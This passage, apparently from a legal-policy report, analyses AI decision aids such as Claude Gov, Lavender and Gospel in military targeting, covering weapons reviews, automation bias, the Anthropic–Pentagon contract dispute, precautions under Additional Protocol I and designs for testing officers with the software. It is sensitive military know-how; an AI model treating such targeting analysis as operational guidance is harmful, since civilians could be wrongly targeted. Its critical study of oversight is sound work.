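Reviewers may not have test results from field conditions when they want them. Assaad and Dorsey think it almost impossible to assemble data that covers every aspect of a battlefield, and note that simulations can't fully reproduce one. Good results can also be misleading. Buchan points out that a system may distinguish fighters from civilians very accurately in tests without anyone being able to explain why, in which case its compliance "may be more luck than judgement". This worry is fair but perhaps a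 little strong, since people trust many medicines on the strength of trials without fully understanding how they work. But doctors can usually test a medicine on people like their patients, while an army can't be sure that its next enemy will resemble the test cases.

Only the armed force could have a record of the model's failures. According to the court's order, Anthropic can't see the prompts that the Pentagon sends to Claude or access the model once it is deployed. Claude Gov includes a monitor that gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores either. So the company couldn't have told a reviewer how often Claude made mistakes in target files. The scores wouldn't have helped the reviewer much anyway, because they rate the risk of a request, not the accuracy of the answer. The military can't supply the figures either if, as its spokesperson told Airwars, it has no way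 of knowing whether AI contributed to particular strikes.

A state that buys a finished system may get even less information about it, but the Red Cross guide says the buyer must still do its own review and can't simply rely on the manufacturer's view of the law or on another state's. McClelland warned that sellers "may well make impressive assertions" about accuracy or legality. Britain says it reviews equipment even when another country's forces already use it. A smaller ally that buys a targeting platform could reasonably start from American test results, if it can get them, but its forces may fight in other places, under different rules and with different data.

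Buchan puts the burden on technical experts to satisfy reviewers that the system is explainable, predictable and secure. If the experts can't provide the evidence, reviewers may have to restrict the system, for example to stable environments, or refuse to approve it. This rule gives suppliers and programme managers a reason to cooperate. But if reviewers applied it literally, they probably couldn't approve any current language model for targeting, since nobody can fully explain how these models produce their answers. A more realistic standard would accept a less complete explanation when the use is narrow and well tested.

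### Whether the users' bias belongs in the review

Lawyers have good reasons to leave automation bias out of an Article 36 review. Article 36 covers weapons, means and methods of warfare, while the duty to verify a target falls on the people who plan and approve the attack. A lawyer could class careless approval as misuse, which the review doesn't cover. Over-reliance also varies between units. West Point cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the matched public sample, and a reviewer in a ministry can't know who will be using the system two years later.

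These objections are weak when the reviewer relies on a human check. Suppose an aid mislabels 4 buildings in every 100, and the reviewer approves it on condition that an analyst confirms each label. If analysts catch only half the mistakes, 2 wrong labels in every 100 still get through. By relying on the check, the reviewer has already assumed that analysts catch the mistakes, so it makes sense to ask for evidence that they do.

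Buchan doesn't discuss automation bias, but part of the article supports considering it in a legal review. Buchan says reviewers must pay close attention to whether a new item makes it harder to comply with distinction, proportionality and precautions. If it does, they should attach conditions that become part of the operating procedures. For Where's Daddy?, the Israeli system that tracks suspects to their homes, Buchan would have reviewers warn commanders about excessive civilian harm and require a careful estimate of it before each attack. These conditions address how people will use the system's output, and an aid that leads trained staff to stop opening the source reports raises the same kind of concern.

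The distinction between expected use and misuse can help reviewers decide what to include. An analyst who shares a password or deletes a warning is misusing the system, while one who has read 300 accurate summaries and doesn't check the next is behaving as the research predicts. Reviewers should therefore include the over-reliance that tests find among typical, properly trained users, and leave individual negligence to the chain of command. Tests of the operator and the software together can measure this over-reliance. Without such tests, reviewers shouldn't treat "a human decides" as a safeguard of known strength.

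### The Anthropic dispute

Suppliers set conditions too. Since early 2026, the best-known limits on military use of a language model have been those in Anthropic's contracts. The company has long banned some uses of Claude, but it agreed to a looser policy for the Pentagon's work. By January 2026, the policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and what the court's order calls "lethal autonomous warfare".

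In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it didn't, he would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

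Anthropic refused. On 27 February, the day before the Iran war began, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation. The main law behind the designation allows the defence secretary to exclude a supplier from sensitive systems because an adversary might sabotage or subvert them. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the formal letter, Michael was still emailing its chief executive, Dario Amodei, about contract wording and wrote that "we are very close here".

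The Pentagon's case rests partly on a general principle. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that filed a brief for the government, argues that a company that has become part of military systems can't expect to keep "a private veto over lawful operations". The institute argues that officials answerable to voters should set the terms of war. For example, Michael said that Anthropic had suggested in December that the Pentagon could call it in real time to ask for an exception. No commander would want to wait for that call. However, the court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy.

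Anthropic's argument was partly technical. Amodei wrote that the company based the limits on its knowledge of Claude's "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. A legal reviewer would want to see the evidence for both claims, however the contract dispute ended. But the company also said that dropping the limits would contradict its values, which isn't a reason a reviewer can test.

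The two sides were closer on the uses of the model than the row suggests. In February a Pentagon spokesman, quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". The two sides disagreed about who should set the limits and whether a supplier could write them down.

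Because the Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two laws, the company sued in two courts, with opposite results. On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism and had broken the first of those laws. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and argued instead that it did not trust the company. The judge accepted that the Pentagon could choose any supplier it liked.

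On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to stop it performing authorised functions (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The ruling meant the Pentagon could keep removing Claude from its systems.

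At the hearing in May, Katsas had also worried that the model was "still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao had called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That is equally true of Claude and the models that replaced it. Unpredictability is a reason to test all of them before they are used on a target file, but it gives little help in choosing between suppliers.

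On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The company argued that the ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Seventeen former officials from both parties backed the request (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree to a rehearing.

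### The terms other suppliers accepted

Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised the company's concerns. If the contracts with OpenAI and xAI follow the January order, the companies whose models replaced Claude in Maven have accepted the clause that Anthropic refused, and the law and the Pentagon's own policy set the limits on their models.

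OpenAI's deal may offer more than a usage policy, because it includes a "safety layer". When OpenAI announced the deal, hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, Amodei called the layer "safety theater" in an internal memo to staff. He was attacking a rival just after his own company's break with the Pentagon, so his remark is poor evidence of how well the layer works. Still, a technical safeguard can refuse a request, whereas Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy.

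### What a contract can and cannot do

A contract applies whether or not anyone classifies the software as a weapon. This is an advantage in the United States, where the Pentagon's review policy covers only weapons and weapon systems. A contract can also take effect on the day of purchase and cover office use as well as targeting. The supplier who drafts it may know more than the buyer about where the model fails.

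The clauses in the Anthropic dispute would have done almost nothing to reduce automation bias. They banned the use of Claude for fully autonomous killing and for mass surveillance of Americans. A commander who approved every target on a list that Claude had ranked would have complied with both bans. Even if Anthropic had won every point in the negotiations, an officer could still have approved a strike based on a summary with a missing date.

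A contract also binds only its parties. When the Pentagon took Claude out of Maven, Anthropic's terms stopped applying. A legal review can instead set conditions on the task, which apply to whichever model performs it. The reviewer can write these conditions into operating procedures that officers must obey, and has to consider every rule of international law that binds the state, not just the uses that worry a particular company. But a state may carry out its review in secret, do it badly or skip it.

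The "any lawful use" clause makes the review more important because it leaves the state, rather than the supplier, to judge which tasks a model can handle. If the state then decides that a decision aid needs no legal review, nothing replaces the supplier's check. The commander still has duties, but they begin only when a target file arrives.

Contracts could be more useful if they gave reviewers missing evidence. Assaad and Dorsey want states to make companies demonstrate compliance before buying from them. A purchase agreement could require the supplier to hand over its test results, give notice before it withdraws or replaces a model, keep an approved version available for a fixed period, and help investigate failures. These terms wouldn't give the supplier a say in military operations, so the Pentagon's objection to a private veto wouldn't apply.

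## What the law requires of the person who approves the attack

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I places most of the duties that apply to each attack on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which includes the commander who approves a strike and the staff who develop the target. Software can help these people, but it has no legal duties of its own. Neither a supplier's contract nor a favourable legal review relieves anyone of the duties that apply to each attack.

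The central duty is to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, thinks this is probably customary law too, in which case it also binds the United States and Israel. Several other duties surround it:

- Forces must take constant care to spare civilians throughout their operations, not only once they have picked a target. An army that leaves its target records unchecked for years will struggle to show that it did so.
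- Planners must apply the proportionality rule, and forces must cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes clear that it would be unlawful.
- States must make legal advisers available to commanders "when necessary", under Article 82.

Article 82 doesn't give lawyers a veto or require them to check every strike. A lawyer who checks a strike usually reads the same file as the commander, and so will miss the same errors unless someone asks for the evidence behind the file.

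If there is doubt about whether a place such as a school or a home has a military use, the Protocol requires attackers to presume that it doesn't. Not every doubt requires a commander to call off an attack, however, and Britain applies the presumption only to substantial doubt that remains after the commander has assessed the available information. The Pentagon used to deny that customary law contained any such presumption. In 2023 it revised its law of war manual to instruct commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. An officer who notices that the only image of a warehouse is 14 months old would therefore have to look for newer information before treating the warehouse as a supply depot.

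### What counts as feasible

When Britain ratified the Protocol in 1998, it said that "feasible" meant practicable or practically possible given all the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. Several other states have adopted nearly the same wording. Under the Pentagon's manual, a commander may decide that a precaution isn't feasible because it would endanger the mission or the commander's own troops.

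The law can therefore excuse a commander from taking a precaution that would hinder the military operation too much, which is unusual in this area of law. As Wolf points out, no state could defend a deliberate attack on civilians by arguing that sparing them would have been too great a military disadvantage. Under Wolf's account of feasibility, a commander must take a precaution if its humanitarian benefit outweighs its military disadvantage. Suppose a slower version of a targeting system would halve the number of civilians it wrongly proposes as targets. If 20 percent of proposals are wrong, the slower version removes 100 wrong names from every 1,000. If only 1 percent are wrong, it removes five, and a commander might reasonably decide that the delay isn't worth it.

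The benefit in this comparison depends on how often staff use the system as well as on its error rate. At 20,000 proposals, halving even the lower error rate removes 100 wrong names. Some precautions, such as correcting a database, take about the same effort however many targets the staff then process. A headquarters that uses the software occasionally could perhaps justify skipping that work, but doing so will be much harder to justify once the software supplies most of its targets.

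There is no agreed way to compare an hour's delay with a civilian life, so two conscientious commanders can still reach different answers.

### The reasonable commander

Courts and lawyers judge a commander's decision by what a reasonable military commander would have done with the information available before the attack. In its 2003 judgment against the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal applied a similar test to proportionality, asking what a reasonably well-informed person would have expected, "making reasonable use of the information available". The test protects a commander who could not have known that a building had changed hands, but not one who had the evidence and didn't look at it.

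In *The Gospel, Lavender, and the Law of Armed Conflict* (Lieber Institute, 2024), Michael Schmitt describes the legal standard as reasonable grounds to believe that the target is lawful, which is less than certainty. Viveros Álvarez writes in *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support* (2024) that rules of engagement require "positive identification", meaning reasonable certainty. Neither phrase corresponds to a percentage, so a lawyer can't say whether a tool that is right nine times in ten meets the standard without knowing what else the staff checked.

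A committee that advised the Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutor on NATO's 1999 bombing campaign said that precautions which work in a very high percentage of cases aren't necessarily inadequate just because they sometimes fail. That helps a commander who relies on a well-tested AI aid. But the committee also said, in a passage that Wolf quotes, that a commander "must set up an effective intelligence gathering system", so a commander who knows that the records are poor has some responsibility for them.

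The campaign's best-known mistake, which did not involve AI, was the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. NATO hit the embassy because staff had put the intended target at the wrong address, and the databases they used to check the target did not show the embassy's current location.

### Precautions before the operator sees a target

Most legal writing on decision aids concentrates on the operator at the end of the process. Wolf argues that the duty to verify starts much earlier, and divides the process into stages at which people can reduce the risk of attacking civilians:

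1. Lawyers and commanders decide which people or objects the force may attack, such as members of a particular armed group.
2. Commanders choose a way of recognising them, for instance with software or by having soldiers look.
3. Developers and staff choose the features that will count as signs of membership.
4. The software applies those features, and an operator accepts or rejects each result.
5. Staff find the person or object, which requires another choice of method and features.

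Lavender's features reportedly included belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant and changing phones often. Neither makes a person a lawful target. They are proxies for membership in an armed group, and the force must be able to show that together they indicate it strongly enough. Someone must also set the threshold score above which the software proposes a person. In Wolf's example, 99% of people who show every feature are militants, but only half of all militants show every feature. Lowering the threshold finds more militants but also wrongly lists more civilians. Choosing it is therefore a decision about precautions, even if it looks like a software setting.

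In the Lieber Institute's *AI-Based Targeting in Gaza* (2024), a survey of expert opinion, Klaudia Klonowska makes a similar point about engineers. They decide whose records to label "Hamas operative" in the training data, and they may help decide whether 90% accuracy is good enough. With a language model, the equivalent decisions include which documents it searches, whether its instructions require dates, and how many targets it shortlists. An approving officer can hardly correct these choices from the summary alone.

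Wolf distinguishes two checks the operator can still make. The first is to look at the proposal and some of the underlying data and judge whether the proposal seems right. The second is to test something the software didn't use. Automation bias probably threatens the first check more, because the operator starts with the software's answer. The second check produces a new fact, but that fact has to be more telling than the target's sex, which Lavender's operators reportedly checked.

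### Whether a human decision is enough

Armed forces often answer concerns about targeting software by saying that a human makes the final decision, as Admiral Cooper did during the Iran war. The legal argument is that the law gives the decision to a person and a decision aid leaves it with that person, so the aid doesn't affect compliance. This follows only if the person has the relevant information, has time to assess it, and is able and willing to refuse the attack.

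Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, argue that these systems do more than assist. Based on reports of Israeli practice since October 2023, they contend that the software now plays a part in identifying, selecting and nominating targets, and can limit or exclude meaningful human involvement in legally significant decisions. On this view, a commander who still has the authority to approve a strike may have lost much of the ability to judge it.

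Schmitt gives a much more reassuring account of the same systems, based on Israeli statements, media reports and discussions with targeting experts. In this account, analysts can apparently open the raw intelligence behind a suggestion from Gospel. If an analyst accepts the target, at least one more senior intelligence officer evaluates it. A planning cell that includes legal advisers then decides whether and how to attack. Schmitt believes Lavender's results go through a similar process, so a 20-second check would be only one of several steps.

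The two accounts differ more on the facts than on the law. Schmitt calls the press reports "exceptionally troubling" if taken at face value, and says it would be a serious concern if analysts accepted whatever the software produced. Dorsey and Bo would presumably be less worried by a procedure in which several people examined the evidence independently. Which account is right depends on what the later reviewers did. If they read the first analyst's conclusion without looking at the intelligence, the extra steps added little, much as adding a second student didn't reduce errors in Skitka's experiment.

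Automation bias makes the information condition harder to meet even when the evidence is easy to reach, because an operator who trusts the summary, or expects the system to warn of problems, may never open the source. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, add that a single smooth interface makes it hard to see where each piece of information came from or how good it is.

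They apply this to the Minab school, where they think commanders should have known of the risk because analysts had flagged uncertainty about the site years earlier. That goes a little too far, because an analyst's note in a tool with no link to the targeting database doesn't show that the commander knew, or could easily have learned, about this school. A stronger argument is that the military knew its records in general were old. Woodcock and Dorsey cite a former Defense Intelligence Agency analyst, interviewed in a Sky documentary, who said that staff repeatedly warned their superiors about records that nobody had reviewed for years. If that is accurate, a reasonable command would have had cause to check the age of every file, even without a warning about Minab.

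### How much time the reviewers had

General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, according to New Kerala's *US Reveals Epic Fury*. A rate of 1,000 targets a day averages one every 86 seconds. If twenty people divided those 1,000 targets among themselves and worked all 24 hours without pause, they would have about 29 minutes for each one.

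The calculation uses a team of 20 because CSET credits a team of that size with doing the targeting work of 2,000. Central Command hasn't said how many people reviewed targets for Iran, and it may well have had far more. The calculation also assumes that one person reviews each target, that everyone works for 24 hours and that all the reviewing happens on the day of the strikes. If the 20 people work 12-hour shifts, each reviewer's time per target falls to about 14 minutes, and if two of them must also check every target, it falls to about seven. One target can also include several buildings, as the compound in Minab did.

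The table applies the same method to other published figures.

| Pace | One target every | Time per target with 20 people on duty | People on duty needed for 30 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 in the first 24 hours | 86 seconds | 29 minutes | 21 |
| About 6,000 in the first 13 days | 3 minutes | 62 minutes | 10 |
| 3,000 a day | 29 seconds | 10 minutes | 63 |
| 1,000 an hour | 3.6 seconds | 72 seconds | 500 |

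The 13-day figure comes from CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 13 Days* (2026). The third row is an ambition that an unnamed European general described in RUSI's *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (2026), and the last is a reported Pentagon aim that Woodcock and Dorsey cite. Both concern identifying or generating targets, and a force might strike only some of them. But at 1,000 an hour, even a brief human check of each would take hundreds of staff. Woodcock and Dorsey also cite a report of 5,000 targets in the war's first 96 hours. That is hard to reconcile with CENTCOM's count, which would leave only about 1,000 for the next nine days.

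The first day's reviews were not necessarily rushed. RUSI writes that the pace was possible only because staff had assembled decades of data. Georgia Tech (2026) similarly credits the long experience behind American procedures for analysing targets and planning strikes. Suppose staff had prepared 900 of the 1,000 targets before the war and needed ten minutes to recheck each one. Rechecking them would take 150 of the 480 hours, leaving more than three hours for each of the 100 new targets.

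Preparing targets in advance solves the shortage of time only if the files stay current. The former analyst in the Sky documentary said that internal rules required staff to revalidate developed targets every three to five years, but that staff took far longer and their leaders accepted the delay. Staff could have done that work in peacetime, so the pace of the war's first day would be a poor excuse for not having done it.

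The law sets no minimum review time. Schmitt notes that an analyst can verify a rocket launcher very quickly but needs to do much more work to decide whether someone who isn't currently fighting is a lawful target. According to Klonowska's summary, Marta Bo and Jessica Dorsey think it impossible to take proper precautions without time to "delve deep into the target", whether or not the staff use AI. Their point applies well to a name on a list or a building with an old record, but less well to a launcher that is about to fire.

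Woodcock and Dorsey fear that fast software will gradually change what counts as feasible. If every headquarters processes hundreds of targets a day, a commander could argue that a longer check isn't practicable, even though the commander's own side chose that pace. The British definition leaves room for this argument because it takes into account all the circumstances at the time. A commander can have good reasons for speed, such as destroying missiles before the enemy launches them, but those reasons apply to particular targets. A barracks that has stood in the same place for 20 years will usually still be there after another half-hour of checking, so a commander should need a specific reason not to wait.

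### Whether the reviewer can and would refuse

An officer with good information and enough time must also be willing to say no. In Klonowska's survey, Tal Mimran and colleagues argue that Israeli procedures always let a commander disregard the software's recommendation. Mimran acknowledges elsewhere that commanders are more likely to accept its recommendations when under pressure. Viveros Álvarez argues that military staff tend to prefer action to inaction when time is short, and that mass-producing targets could reduce human control to pressing a button.

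Schmitt thinks commanders are especially unlikely to defer entirely to machines, because they tend to trust their own abilities and don't want to lose control. Schmitt also warns that an analyst who trusts experience too much may ignore a correct warning from the software. The West Point experiment suggests that people can trust software too much or too little, since the cadets followed some wrong advice and probably rejected some correct advice that they needed.

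A headquarters can compare how often its reviewers reject targets with how often the aid is wrong. If tests show that the aid is wrong about one target in ten, but reviewers reject only one in a hundred, they are catching at most a tenth of its errors. Their approval then provides very little protection, even if they are allowed to refuse.

### The reply that the law doesn't require perfection

A defender of decision aids can concede all these weaknesses and still argue that the law requires reasonable conduct, not freedom from error. Commanders have always relied on reports they couldn't check. If a sergeant with a good record misidentifies a building and nothing in the file contradicts the report, a commander who relies on it hasn't necessarily broken the law. It would be odd to hold commanders to a stricter rule when they rely on software that makes fewer mistakes than the sergeant.

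This argument is a good reply to anyone who treats every wrong strike, or every sign of automation bias, as a violation, but it does little to support the claim that a human decision is enough, because it requires that decision to be reasonable. Whether the decision was reasonable depends on what the commander knew about the aid, what evidence the commander could have obtained and why there wasn't more time. Jovchevski and colleagues use much the same test for over-reliance.

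The comparison with the sergeant also has limits. A commander can ask the sergeant to explain an identification, and can learn over the years when to be sceptical. A language model's explanations of its reasoning are not dependable, and if the Pentagon keeps replacing the model, the commander has no long record to learn from. A commander can still reasonably rely on a model, but needs test results in place of that experience.

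### Whether the law could require the software

Some lawyers think decision aids can improve compliance. Software can find a report that an analyst might overlook among thousands. Schmitt argues that Gospel and Lavender could bring together everything known about a target, update it faster than people can and leave more time for assessing it. Schmitt even considers it "at least arguable" that failing to use such tools would sometimes breach the duty to take feasible precautions.

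Wolf's account of feasibility supports this argument, although Wolf doesn't claim that current tools meet the test. Wolf sees no inherent reason for AI to produce more false identifications than people. If a force already has a tool that verifies targets better, and can use it without much delay, refusing to use it looks like failing to take a feasible precaution. Lawyers commonly reason the same way about guided weapons. A state doesn't have to buy them, but a commander who has one available may have to use it if an unguided bomb would needlessly endanger civilians.

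Nobody has published evidence that a current targeting aid meets this condition, and Airwars' figures from Somalia don't settle whether one does. Assaad and Dorsey write that the promised benefits are hard to reconcile with reports from Gaza, which suggest that faster targeting can encourage reliance on unverified output. Those reports are disputed and don't compare the software with a slower human process.

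The benefit Schmitt expects also depends on what commanders do with the time they save. Suppose software cuts the time needed to prepare a file from four hours to one. The staff can spend the other three hours looking for signs of civilian use, or they can prepare three more targets, which could leave less time for verification. So any duty to use the software would be a duty to use it for checking targets, not for producing a longer list.

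### Judging proportionality with a model's help

To judge proportionality, the commander estimates the civilian harm and the military advantage, then decides whether the harm would be excessive. A model can contribute different things to each of these three steps.

A language model can be most useful in estimating harm to civilians. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a Palantir application, used by the US Air Force, whose optional AI tools can search documents and other unstructured data for signs that civilians are at risk. Such a search could find a report that families have moved into a factory, which might otherwise never reach the person planning the strike. A model could also point out consequences that a blast estimate leaves out, such as a hospital losing power.

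A single estimate of expected deaths can omit information the commander needs to take precautions. Suppose six caretakers live permanently in one building, and another building has a one-in-ten chance of containing 60 workers. If a strike would kill everyone inside, the expected number of deaths is six in both cases. But planners might avoid almost all the harm at the second building by waiting for the shift to end. A model that reports the uncertainty and the workers' hours would help the commander take that precaution. If it reports only "6", the commander might not consider waiting.

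Military advantage is harder to estimate because it depends on the commander's plan. Britain and several other states assess the advantage expected from an attack as a whole, rather than from each part separately. A bridge may matter only because another unit will attack the next morning. A model that scores each target separately could miss that connection, and a model given the plan could exaggerate the bridge's importance in line with that plan.

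Data alone can't settle whether the harm is excessive. The Red Cross commentary on the Protocol leaves commanders a fairly broad margin of judgement and appeals to their common sense and good faith. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, a 2025 benchmark of language models that choose military targets, shows the limits of automatic scoring. It counts how often a model strikes purely civilian targets, which it treats as crossing a clear legal line. It also counts strikes on targets with both civilian and military uses, but these need a proportionality assessment that the count can't provide, so a high count doesn't mean that the model broke the law.

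Numbers can influence that assessment without deciding it. The US military used to set a "non-combatant casualty cut-off value", the number of expected civilian deaths above which a more senior commander had to approve the strike. It had dropped the term from its doctrine by 2018. The number determined who made the decision, not whether the strike was lawful. But a commander who sees an estimate of 12 under a limit of 20 may feel the matter is settled, even if the target is so minor that 12 deaths would plainly be excessive. Psychologists call this anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number one sees.

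A written recommendation could have a similar effect, as it did on many of the cadets Tossell and colleagues studied. It therefore seems sensible to let a model gather facts, show uncertainty and list considerations on both sides, but not label a strike "proportionate". If staff do ask for a verdict, the commander should write down their own judgement before reading the model's, since they may find it hard to say afterwards what they would have decided without it.

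## Testing the operator and the software together, and designing the interface

A commander who has not used a language model for long needs test results to know when to rely on it, and those results have to cover the staff as well as the software. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Testers can measure whether approval is enough at a particular headquarters by testing the operator, the software and the working procedure together as a human-machine team.

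### Why a model's accuracy score is not enough

Suppose two aids are each 95% accurate, so each makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 recommendations. The first makes absurd mistakes, such as placing a tank battalion in the sea, and reviewers catch 45 of them. The second picks plausible but wrong buildings, and reviewers catch 10. Five mistakes get through with the first and 40 with the second, although the two aids are equally accurate.

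Real mistakes may well resemble the second kind. An officer quoted in Militarnyi's *Artificial Intelligence Creates Battle Plans Faster Than Humans Can* said the errors in the US Air Force's planning experiments were subtle. For example, the software might choose the wrong sensor for the weather, but it didn't send tanks on air missions.

A test score also applies only to material like that used in the test. Probasco and colleagues give the example of software that learned to spot flooded buildings in pictures of Houston and might do badly in Russia or Germany, where the landscape looks different. The accuracy of language models varies by task too. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, cite a benchmark on which leading models invented answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. The figures are from 2025 and out of date, but their wide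 range is a good reason to distrust any single accuracy figure.

Designers can also be wrong about how people will behave. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a CSET report (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), describes the flight-control software that Boeing added to the 737 Max. Boeing based its hazard ratings for the software on assumptions about how pilots would respond if it activated by mistake. Investigators examined three flights on which that happened, two of which crashed, and found that the pilots' responses didn't match the assumptions on any of them. A targeting procedure that depends on officers noticing old records relies on the same kind of assumption until someone tests it.

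### How to run a team test

A test of a targeting cell could go as follows.

1. Testers collect cases with known answers. They can use old target files where later evidence settled what the building was, or photograph sites on their own training ranges. The files should be as long and untidy as real ones.
2. They plant errors of both kinds. In some files the aid gives wrong advice, such as a summary that calls a food store a supply depot. In others it fails to mention something important, such as a playground in the imagery. A competent reviewer must be able to find each error in the time available, or the test will measure luck.
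3. They also prepare a correct version of each file and decide at random which officers see which version. Otherwise the files with wrong advice might simply be harder, as may have happened in the Tomahawk experiment.
4. The officers use the real screens and procedures and work to real deadlines. A targeting cell might need several full shifts, because people check less carefully as the hours pass.
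5. A comparison group reviews the same files without the aid, as in Skitka's experiment, because some officers would miss the playground anyway. Testers should score the aid alone too, to see whether the officers improve on it.
6. Testers count the errors caught, the errors passed and the good advice refused. They also log which documents each officer opened.

The three counts in the last step need to stay separate. In this invented example, two teams each review 1,000 files, 100 of which contain planted errors.

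| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors caught | 80 | 60 |
| Planted errors passed | 20 | 40 |
| Good advice refused, out of 900 | 180 | 18 |
| Files judged correctly | 80% | 94.2% |

Team B scores much higher on overall accuracy, but it passes twice as many errors. If a refusal means that another analyst spends half an hour on the file, Team A's 162 extra refusals take 81 hours of work and prevent 20 wrong approvals. Most people would probably accept the extra work for fixed buildings, but they might not if each refusal gave a missile launcher time to fire. A commander needs all three counts to make that choice.

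The hardest decision is how many errors to plant. If one file in ten contains an error, officers soon learn to be suspicious and catch more errors than they would at work, but with one in a hundred the test takes much longer. Airport security partly solves this problem with software that inserts fictional images of weapons among the X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener notices. A headquarters could do something similar during exercises, or in peacetime when staff revalidate old targets, but it would need a reliable way to stop a planted file from ever reaching a unit with weapons.

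### How many planted errors a test needs

Suppose officers catch a proportion p of planted errors with the old screen and q with a new one. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs roughly this many planted errors:

n = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

If the old screen's catch rate is 50% and the new one's is 70%, the calculation is 7.85 × (0.25 + 0.21) / 0.04, which rounds up to 91.

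| Catch rates to compare | Planted errors in each group |
|---|---|
| 50% and 80% | 36 |
| 50% and 70% | 91 |
| 50% and 60% | 385 |

Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of errors needed, so a small test can miss a useful improvement.

The formula assumes that every judgement is independent, so it gives too low a number when one officer makes ten of them, because a careful officer tends to do well on all ten. If each officer sees ten planted errors and the correlation between one officer's results is a modest 0.1, the number of errors needed grows by a factor of 1.9. Each group then needs 173 errors instead of 91, which takes 18 officers.

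If one file in 20 contains an error, each of those officers has to review 200 files, which takes about 33 hours at ten minutes a file. If the rate is one in 100, each has to review 1,000 files, which takes about 167 hours, or four working weeks. Armed forces spend far more than that on testing missiles, but few headquarters could spare 36 officers for a month whenever a supplier updates its model. A realistic compromise is to run a full test for the first approval and shorter tests for later versions, with the shorter tests designed to detect only large drops in the catch rate.

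### Changing what the reviewer sees

Most evidence on interface design comes from medicine and online experiments, so it is a better guide to the direction of an effect in targeting than to its size. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Romeo and Conti which found that the most effective designs make people engage critically with the software's output and verify it independently.

One such design asks reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the advice. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists who read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded provisional findings first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. Surprisingly, they took no longer, but they found the advice less useful and were less likely to ask a colleague when they disagreed with it. Recording a judgement first therefore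 seems to make people stick to their own view rather than calibrate their reliance on the advice. It would prevent some commission errors, but it would also lead reviewers to reject some good advice.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) studied 199 people who used AI advice to choose healthier ingredients for meals. Designs that forced people to think, for instance by making them decide first or wait for the advice, reduced over-reliance compared with designs that only explained the advice. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so a military that chose its software by user preference might get a design that does less to prevent over-reliance.

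In targeting, the first judgement has to come from someone who can see the raw evidence, because an approving officer who has only the model's summary has already seen its advice. The analyst who opens the imagery could record a judgement before the software displays its label. But the analyst would then have to take a proper first look at every site, which is some of the work that headquarters bought the software to avoid.

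Showing sources and their dates takes less work, because the database often holds the date already. The dermatology experiment suggests that a citation helps most when the reviewer opens it and the source reveals the mistake. A team test could measure the effect of dates by planting the same 14-month-old image in two versions of the screen, one with the date beside the claim and one without.

Warnings can stop being useful when there are too many of them. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita write that during the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, the cockpit produced so many alerts that the crew found it overwhelmingly difficult to recognise what was happening. If most records in a database are more than a year old, a red age warning will appear on most files and officers will stop noticing it. It would be better to print the date next to every claim and reserve the warning for files with no recent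 evidence of military use.

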